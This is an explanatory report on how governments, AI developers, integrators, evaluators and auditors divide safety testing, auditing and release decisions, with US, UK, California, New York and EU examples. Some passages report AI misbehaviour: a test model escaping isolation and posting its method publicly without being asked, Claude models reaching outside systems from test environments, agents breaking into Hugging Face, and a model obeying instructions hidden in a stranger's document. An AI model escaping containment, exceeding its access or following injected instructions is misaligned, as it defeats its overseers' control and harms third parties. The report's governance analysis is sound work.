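# Public-private partnership in AI governance: how government, developers, integrators and evaluators divide the work

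## The parties, their tasks and how they came to work together

In a public-private partnership in AI governance, governments and private organisations share the work of keeping AI systems safe. They work together because each has something the other needs. Governments make law, hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and answer to the public when something goes wrong. Companies have the models, the data centres and most of the specialists. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, companies developed nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, and only a few firms can build the most capable ones.

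In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its AI testing body, the UK government wrote that most testing of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. This claim is a little strong, since developers run their own tests for cyber and biological risks, though mostly without the secret material.

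### The parties

An invented but ordinary purchase shows who is involved. A benefits agency with a backlog of claims buys an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. The agent reads claim forms and supporting records, compares them with the eligibility rules, writes to claimants for missing papers, and proposes a payment or refusal to a caseworker. Real governments are moving in this direction. On 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps Americans navigate government services. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Secretary of State said people could soon use it to apply for a first passport entirely online.

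The frontier developer is the company that trained the model underneath the claims agent. The term refers to makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually define it by the computing power a company uses in training and by its revenue. The agency never dealt with this company. It bought the agent from an integrator, a software firm that licensed the model and added the agency's rulebook, a connection to the case files, permission to send letters, and some safeguards of its own. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use. The British trade association techUK points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, which makes the purchase one of the most important points of control.

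Other parties judge the system without building or running it. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and may work inside the developer, for a government or independently. An auditor is an outside body that checks a company's conduct and controls against a stated standard and signs a conclusion. An insurer agrees to cover certain losses, so it has a financial stake in how likely they are. techUK reports that insurers already weigh a company's safety checks when they decide what to cover.

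The private parties can have conflicting interests. The NYU center lists the idea of a unified "private sector" among the false premises of current AI governance. With the claims agent, for example, the integrator would like to know every weakness in the model it has licensed, but the developer has commercial and security reasons not to disclose some of them.

Government is not one party either, at least not in what it does. It acts in five capacities:

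- as rule-maker, when it passes laws or sets standards;
- as tester, when its own scientists examine a model;
- as customer, when an agency buys a product;
- as funder, when it pays for research;
- as enforcer, when it investigates and penalises.

The July 2023 White House announcement *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* covers most of these capacities. Officials promised an executive order and legislation, pointed to $140 million for seven new research institutes, said guidance was coming on how federal agencies buy AI, and noted that agencies were using existing powers against unlawful discrimination. It leaves out only the tester, because the United States did not yet have one. These capacities can conflict, because the government that wants the claims backlog cleared by spring may also have to penalise the supplier.

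### Four tasks, and who knows what

The work consists of four tasks. Building means training the model and turning it into a product, so in the example the developer and the integrator share it. Deploying means choosing what the system is for, connecting it to real cases and supervising it day to day. Evaluating means measuring what the system can do and how it behaves. Assuring means giving people who did not do the measuring good reason to be confident that a system or a company meets a standard.

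Each task needs information, and the information about the claims agent sits in many different places.

| Party | What it knows about the claims agent | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | How it trained the model, what its own safety tests found, when it will change the model | That a benefits agency relies on the model, and for which decisions |
| Integrator | The instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards it added; the results of its product tests | The developer's unpublished test results |
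| Benefits agency (deployer) | The case files and eligibility rules; how often caseworkers overrule the agent; which decisions claimants appeal | What changed in the model's last update |
| Independent evaluator | How the model or the agent performed on the evaluator's own tests | Whatever lies outside the access it obtained |
| Auditor | What a company's procedures require and whether staff followed them | How the agent behaves in situations that left no record |
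| Insurer | What the applicant disclosed, and losses at other clients | How often agents of this kind fail over several years |
| Government testing centre | Classified threat information; test results from several developers' models | How one agency's product behaves |
| Claimant | The true facts of the claim | Often, that an agent handled it |

Suppose the developer has found that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document supplied by a stranger. The developer does not know that a benefits agency feeds the model thousands of strangers' documents a week. The integrator knows about the documents but has not seen the developer's test, and the agency sees only that some odd claims are getting through.

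The UK government attributed such gaps to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal problems and safety concerns, so telling everyone to share more will not close them. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another, and in 2023 developers had no clear channel for sharing information with the government. The UK proposed that its institute might serve as a trusted go-between.

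### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, which causes real confusion about what a given piece of paper is worth.

In 2025 the US government's testing centre and its British counterpart evaluated systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, and found security problems. Both companies then described the improvements they had made as a result, according to *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency that houses the centre. Such an evaluation can reveal a flaw that nobody suspected but cannot show that no others remain, and the British institute said at its founding that it would not designate any system as "safe".

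An audit compares conduct with a standard. In a financial audit, an independent accountancy firm examines a company's accounts so that outsiders can have confidence in them. An independent report for the UK government uses this example to explain what AI auditing could become. An auditor of the integrator might check whether it tested each new version of the claims agent before installing it, as its own policy requires. The integrator could pass this audit even if its policy called for the wrong tests.

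Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company applies to a certification body for a certificate. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, assesses the competence of certification bodies under another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the integrator's management system, so the integrator could hold one and still sell a poor claims agent.

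Assurance is the broadest of the terms. Talita Dias of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, defines it as assessing and communicating whether an AI system or any part of it is trustworthy, and treats evaluations, audits and certificates as tools for doing so. Dias adds in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that developers or deployers may do this work themselves, pay an outside firm to do it, or face scrutiny from independent bodies such as universities and civil society groups. An insurer, for example, might agree to cover the agency's supplier on the basis of the developer's test results, an auditor's opinion on the integrator and the integrator's certificate. The insurer is then relying on the skill of the people who produced those documents, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* records that outside assurance firms have trouble finding skilled staff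 and keeping pace with AI development.

### What "partnership" covers

The term "partnership" covers at least four kinds of arrangement, and the best way to tell them apart is by what happens when a party breaks a commitment.

A party that breaks a voluntary agreement usually faces embarrassment and nothing more. Most of the arrangements between the US government and frontier developers are voluntary. A contract, by contrast, gives the wronged party a claim in court. The benefits agency has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the developer, but the agency can enforce only its contract with the integrator.

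A government can also delegate a public power to a private body, which then does a job that officials would otherwise do. The main such proposal in AI is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI companies achieve outcomes the government has set. A body that does the job badly can lose its licence. Lawmakers working on AI audit laws have taken up versions of the idea.

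Finally, there are industry rules backed by law. Companies or their associations write the rules, drawing on technical knowledge that officials lack, and a statute makes them enforceable. A voluntary agreement can develop into this kind of arrangement. The White House and the leading developers acknowledged in an accord they signed in September 2026 that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

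One purchase can involve several of these arrangements. For example, the agency's contract might require the integrator to hold a certificate, and the developer might have voluntarily submitted the underlying model to government tests.

### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises at the White House. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts; to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); to help outsiders report vulnerabilities; and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies signed up that September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as a bridge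 to government action. The companies did not have to use a particular tester or meet a particular standard, and the White House set no penalty for breaking the promises.

In November 2023, the UK turned its temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between the parties. Ministers said the institute would not be a regulator and would bear no responsibility for any decision to release a model. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order led to a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST.

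To get models to test, the US institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* also records a plan to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with the British institute. The memoranda improved on the 2023 promises because they named a tester and gave it access to the models. But Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding.

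In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had no power to impose limits, so it is unclear which ones Lutnick meant. Its mission did change. The centre was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. Its core work continued much as before, with voluntary agreements, tests of American models and cooperation with the British.

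That core grew in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that its scientists could test the models' underlying capabilities.

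Meanwhile, politicians and companies were turning back towards oversight. Three documents appeared in one week of June 2026: executive order 14409, under which government tests certain models before release; a proposal from OpenAI for a federal framework; and a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the U.S. House of Representatives. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the three. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill to provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, followed in July. In early August, officials agreed a new voluntary framework with the largest companies but kept its contents private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

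The accord of 29 September followed a series of alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to put in place internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing or had previously promised some of this, and quote critics who want legal liability and regulation instead. Two weeks later Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

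Interest in oversight has so far exceeded the capacity to carry it out. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that by November 2026 the US centre had been renamed yet again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this will lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep to the September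 accord.

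## How to decide which party should do which task

Each party in the claims-agent example is better suited to some tasks than others. The developer understands the model better than anyone else, but loses sales if a test goes badly. The US government can make law and keep secrets, but its testing centre is small and short of money. Deciding who should do a task therefore means asking what the task requires, who already has it and who could get it.

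### Six questions to ask about a task

- Who has the information? Each party to the claims agent holds a different part of it.
- Who has the skill? Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists as well as people who know how to get the most out of a model.
- Who has an incentive to find bad news? A good tester gains from reporting a flaw, or at least loses nothing.
- Who has the legal authority? Only some bodies can demand documents, impose fines or stop a release.
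- Who has access to secrets? Some tests need classified knowledge of weapons, and others need a company's trade secrets.
- Who answers to the public? Voters, legislatures and courts can hold an official to account for a bad decision more easily than they can a contractor.

A party can hire skilled people, get information through a contract or a law, and have staff vetted to see classified material. Incentives are much harder to change. A company that loses sales when its model fails a test will still lose them after it hires more safety researchers. Legal authority has to come from a legislature, and a private firm usually answers to the public only through the government body that supervises it. So it makes sense to consider incentives, authority and answerability first, and then ask whether money and access can make up for what is missing.

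Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent, here a person or firm, not an AI agent) to do a job that the principal cannot fully watch, and the agent's goals differ slightly from the principal's. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring has this problem with an electrician. The benefits agency has it with the integrator, and the integrator has it with the developer.

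An auditor helps only if its interests align with those of the people who rely on the audit. When the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor serves both the developer and the public that reads its opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

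### The Oxford scheme

The most detailed published scheme covers only a narrow part of the problem, which is who should develop an evaluation. It appears in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developing an evaluation means working out which danger to look for, writing the questions or tasks, finding ways to draw out the model's full ability and deciding how to score the answers. Running the finished test is a separate job, although the two overlap because people often cannot interpret a result without knowing how the test was built.

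The memo describes four arrangements. A government institute can do all the work itself, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow. It can bring in contractors to work alongside its staff, which adds specialists and keeps classified material accessible but takes some extra coordination. The institute or the AI companies can give grants to outside groups, which are freer to experiment and can replicate one another's work, though officials see less of how these groups work. Or AI companies can develop the evaluations themselves, cheaply and with great expertise, but they have an obvious conflict of interest.

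Thurnherr and colleagues speak of nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements but number only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how much specialist knowledge of the subject the work needs;
- how sensitive the information is;
- how urgent the evaluation is;
- whether the developer of the evaluation has good reason to want the harm prevented.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it needs;
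- what it costs;
- what technical skill it needs;
- how easily somebody else can verify that the evaluation works.

The access an evaluation needs depends partly on how the company will release the model. If the weights will be public, criminals can retrain the model, so the people designing tests for misuse need to be able to retrain it too. Weights can also leak, so testers should sometimes treat a closed model as if it were open. The memo also warns against exaggerating the need for security clearances. Much of the work on biological risk requires none, because a test can measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods. If harm could come soon and no good test exists, the job should go to whoever can do it fastest.

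Officials first rule out any party that lacks the skill, money, clearance or access for the task, then choose among the rest based on speed and whether each party is independent enough for the stakes. If a capable party has a conflict of interest, officials should ask whether a public body would notice a bad evaluation, and how long that would take. This is a practical way to address the principal-agent problem, since a conflict of interest does less damage when the work is easy to check.

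The memo works through three cases.

| Evaluation | Main considerations | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons? (Testers get almost full access to its internal workings) | Classified information, extensive access, severe harm | Government institutes, in-house |
| Does the model help people towards a bioweapon using unclassified information? (Studies of how much it helps human users) | Scarce expertise, little need for secrets or special access, severe harm | Outside groups with public funding; perhaps also companies, under a legal duty |
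| Can people misuse the model for cyberattacks? (Testers see only its inputs and outputs) | Expertise inside and outside government, mostly unclassified information, severe harm | Outside groups with public funding; perhaps also companies, under a legal duty |

The scheme's most useful feature is that it assigns the two biological cases differently. Giving all biological testing to government and all cyber testing to private firms would be simpler, but it would send unclassified work to the few people with clearances.

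The scheme does not weight its criteria, so two sensible officials could apply it to the same evaluation and disagree. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that it is not a detailed algorithm and say that the answers will change as risks and methods change. The answer for cyber evaluations may already need revising. Under executive order 14409, the US government uses a classified threshold for cyber abilities to decide which models the order covers, so an outside group without clearance cannot know exactly what the threshold is.

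### From developing tests to running them

The Oxford memo builds on a broader study, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which examined nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while the public body checks the auditors.

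Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues base a three-step procedure on this pattern. Officials assess how critical an audit is on those four factors, identify who has the capacity to do it or could build that capacity efficiently, and then choose the auditor whose strengths fit. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for severe dangers that require access to the model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run simpler tests that need only ordinary access.

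The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The study describes how regimes divide the work but does not measure how well they perform. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to illustrate the dangers of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A regime with heavy public involvement can therefore still delegate crucial safety checks to the company being regulated.

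Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, proposes a simpler division. Government names the risks it wants tested, outside evaluators build and run the tests, and developers agree to give early access. The company argues that this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies. It could, but Scale AI would be a natural candidate to do the testing, and developers could refuse access because the system would be voluntary.

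### Should government or private firms run the assessments?

Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to do most of the auditing and government to oversee them. They think officials should set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. They give two main reasons for leaving most audits to private bodies. Governments have trouble hiring and retaining enough experts and adapting as fast as the industry does, and private auditing stops any single institution from gaining too much power over AI.

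The argument about expertise describes some governments better than others. It fits the US centre well, but according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. The flaws that British and American testers found also led OpenAI and Anthropic to make improvements. Governments can evidently do this work if they pay for it, although they will still struggle to match industry salaries.

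The argument about power has become stronger. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, where they would report to the director of its science office and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A centre that takes no money from developers can still come under pressure from politicians who want a favoured company to succeed, or one that criticises them to struggle.

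Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questions whether the United States needs a private assessment industry. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, as with FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, which relies on accredited outside firms. Khan argues that with only roughly five frontier developers to assess, government-run assessment might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. It would also keep the work close to classified data.

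However, the number of developers is a poor measure of the workload, because each company produces many versions of its models and also uses unreleased ones internally. Khan acknowledges this and thinks a mixture of public and private assessment would be reasonable if volume grows. Stein and colleagues estimate that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. They also scaled staffing in other industries to the size of the US generative AI industry, then $25 billion. Government would need 100 to 200 auditing staff at the staffing levels used for medical devices, 600 to 900 at those for aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 at those for nuclear cybersecurity. These figures are rough, and the industry has grown since.

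If each specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, a figure chosen only for illustration, the US centre's annual budget of $10 million would pay for 25 people. The $100 million a year that Khan finds implied in a draft House bill would pay for 250. That is above the medical-device range but well below the aviation range, and it would leave nothing for secure computing. Government-run assessment is affordable by the standards of the industry it would oversee, but Congress would have to spend far more than it does now.

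The small number of developers also weakens the case for private auditors, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* does not fully address. An auditor with five possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Brundage and colleagues blame a similar dependence on clients for the failures at Enron and Wirecard, which is why they want new ways of paying auditors.

Personal ties are a less useful guide. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives regard existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. One example was METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined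 the board after the investigation ended. A government centre would face similar suspicions because, as Khan points out, it would have to recruit people who have worked at the same few companies. Both government and private evaluators therefore need rules on recusal and on moving between jobs.

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 lists what the company believes only the federal government can supply: classified intelligence, expertise in cyber defence and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, secure computing environments, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. The list is right about intelligence and diplomacy but less convincing about expertise, since many biologists and security specialists work outside government, and some have clearances.

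OpenAI also wants the government's centre to develop some of its methods with developers. Khan replies that the list does not justify this. If only government has these assets, that is a reason for government to run the evaluations, and it could acquire the model access, methods and talent it lacks. But government's main advantage is partly theoretical for now because, as Khan also notes, the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified knowledge in model tests do not yet exist in usable form.

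Anthropic (2026) takes a middle position. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would require developers to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law passing, while government built up its own ability to evaluate. Government evaluation could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. This makes sense if speed matters, but people tend to defend temporary arrangements once they are in place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

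The two positions overlap, because Brundage and colleagues want strong public oversight and Khan accepts some private assessment. Khan's argument for government testing is the stronger one when the dangers are most severe, because there are few developers, the government holds the relevant secrets, and a private tester would be most dependent on its clients. This holds only if the testing centre has enough staff and some protection from political pressure, and the US centre currently has neither. For audits of a company's procedures, it looks more sensible to have private auditors do the work under public oversight, because these audits need fewer secrets and resemble what private auditors already do.

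### Keeping the standard, the test and the release decision apart

Someone has to decide what counts as safe enough, find out whether a particular model meets that standard, and choose whether to release it. A developer acting alone does all three, and each decision can distort the others. The developer can pick a standard its model will pass, and if it has a launch date, it has a reason to stop testing early. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model too soon.

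Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. A testing centre that also approves releases will take the blame if something goes wrong, so it may ask for more tests than it needs. An intelligence agency might want to use a dangerous capability that it is supposed to assess. The UK avoided the first of these conflicts by giving its institute no responsibility for release decisions.

OpenAI would also separate the roles. Under its blueprint, the US centre would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards. The company would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. Anthropic describes an option in which an agency could act against a company, but only for listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own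 assessment of the risk.

Separation can still fail if the tested companies shape the standard. OpenAI wants the centre to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Developers would also supply their own measurements. Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous." Because developers' knowledge is hard to do without here, Khan proposes taking their advice, publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body.

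Each additional party adds time because it needs access to the model, has to learn how it behaves and may repeat earlier work. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) records that the June executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, reportedly down from 90 days after lobbying. A month is a long delay for a company racing its competitors, yet it leaves little time to understand a new kind of system.

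OpenAI proposes a legal deadline and would let the developer release its model if the centre missed it. As Khan observes, the requirement would then be weakest when the centre was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. This seems right for the most severe risks, because a company can recover from a few weeks' delay more easily than the public can recover from a biological attack. Some of the delay can also be avoided if officials write the standard before a model exists and testers start on early versions, so that only the final checks hold up the release.

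### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is valuable only if it catches things the first one missed. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws and each of two reviewers misses 30 percent of them. The first reviewer misses 300. If the second works independently, it misses 30 percent of those, so both reviewers miss 90 flaws, or 9 percent.

Now suppose that the second reviewer simply repeats the first one's result 80 percent of the time and does its own work otherwise. Of the 300 flaws that the first reviewer missed, the second repeats the mistake on 240. It examines the other 60 afresh and misses 18 of them. Together the reviewers miss 258 flaws, or about 26 percent:

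0.30 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.258

The second review reduced the missed flaws only from 300 to 258. A much weaker reviewer who found just 14 percent of flaws but worked entirely independently would have done as well.

Reviewers rarely copy each other openly, but they can still make the same mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend outside auditors partly as a guard against groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. AI evaluators form a small community with similar training, so some of this could affect outsiders too. A legally independent government centre could still repeat a developer's errors if it ran that developer's benchmark on that developer's data. Common standards make results easier to compare, but they also make it more likely that everyone overlooks the same flaw. Officials choosing a second reviewer should therefore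 consider its methods and background as well as who pays it.

### The main tasks

Applying the six questions to the main tasks gives the following division of work. The release decision is the hardest to assign, because the party that knows most about the model also has the strongest reason to release it.

| Task | What matters most | Best-placed party | What that party lacks, and how to supply it |
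|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model during training | Information, skill | Frontier developer | A reason to look for bad news; outsiders can check its methods and results |
| Setting the safety standard | Legal authority, answerability | Government | Technical knowledge; developers and outside experts can give published advice |
| Testing for dangers that involve classified knowledge | Access to secrets, incentive | Government testing centre | Staff and model access; legislators can provide money and a right of access |
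| Testing for severe dangers with unclassified knowledge | Skill, incentive | Several independent evaluators with different methods | Secure access and steady income; government can negotiate access and fund the work |
| Auditing a company's controls | Incentive, skill | Private auditor under public oversight | Freedom from its client; payment and appointment rules can reduce the dependence |
| Testing a finished product, such as the claims agent | Information about tools, data and users | Integrator, with checks by the deployer | The developer's test results; a contract can require disclosure |
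| Watching the system in use | Information about real cases | Deployer | Knowledge of model changes; the integrator and developer can send notices |
| Deciding on release | Information, legal authority, answerability | Developer in ordinary cases; a public authority able to intervene when the risk is severe | An incentive for caution in the developer and knowledge of the model in the authority; independent test results help with both |

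## What developers test, decide and disclose themselves

A frontier developer starts testing a model long before anyone outside the company sees it, and usually decides alone whether to release it. Government testers, auditors and integrators then build on the developer's findings, so they can easily inherit its mistakes.

### From risk assessment to incident report

A developer sets out its rules for itself in a safety framework. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. They cover roughly the same dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. A framework commits the company before it knows how its next model will score. The company can rewrite the framework later, and all three have done so.

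The developer publishes the test results in a system card, a document about a particular model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because the company decided not to release that model to the general public.

Developers start by assessing risk. Their staff ask how the model could contribute to a catastrophe and turn each answer into something they can test. For biology, Anthropic separated two dangers, the first of which can arise long before the second. A model might help people with basic technical training make known weapons, or it might help expert teams make new and far worse ones.

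Developers next test the model's capabilities. Automated question sets are easy to run but give little evidence of whether someone could carry out a real project, so developers also watch people use the model. Anthropic had biologists use Mythos Preview to plan how to recover a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders looked for errors that would make the plan fail. Like the government's testers, developers often use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could help with known weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for new ones.

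Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, a researcher told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It succeeded, and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far on most measures, but thought it probably posed a greater risk from misbehaviour than any earlier model, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

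The developer then adds safeguards, such as classifiers (smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content) and tighter security around the weights. Its staff attack these safeguards to see if they hold. The safeguards need to be tested separately from the model's abilities, because a model with dangerous abilities may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough.

Executives use those results to decide on release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its own framework did not require this restriction, so the most important safety decision about the model came from the executives' judgement, not the published rules. They were cautious this time, but executives under more financial pressure could have released the model widely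 without breaking the framework.

Models also pose risks before public release. Employees use new models first, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

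After release, the developer monitors use. Anthropic chose to monitor its partners' cyber work without automatically blocking it, because defending a network requires many of the same techniques as attacking one. Such monitoring can reveal a pattern across thousands of customers, but the developer may not know what any one customer uses the model for, as with the claims agent.

The last step is reporting, when the developer tells officials or the public what went wrong. Reporting was voluntary until recently.

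### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made much of this voluntary routine mandatory. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

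As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with these two as a measure on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but SB 315 also requires outside audits.

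The EU's AI Act covers more companies, since it applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe. They must keep technical documentation, give integrators the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act covers all this in a few lines, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with the details. Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

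| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
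| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025 for new models; fines from 2 August 2026 |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would risk a penalty of up to $600 million in Europe. In California, a single violation would cost it at most $1 million, about the annual cost of two or three specialist staff.

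Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so promises that were previously backed only by its reputation now have some legal force. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The developer can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

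SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. The European Code comes closer, because its signatories must set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds them.

AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This seems correct for the many questions on which nobody yet knows what good practice is. But publishing test results protects the public only if someone outside the company can tell whether the tests were any good.

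### Why regulators depend on company evidence

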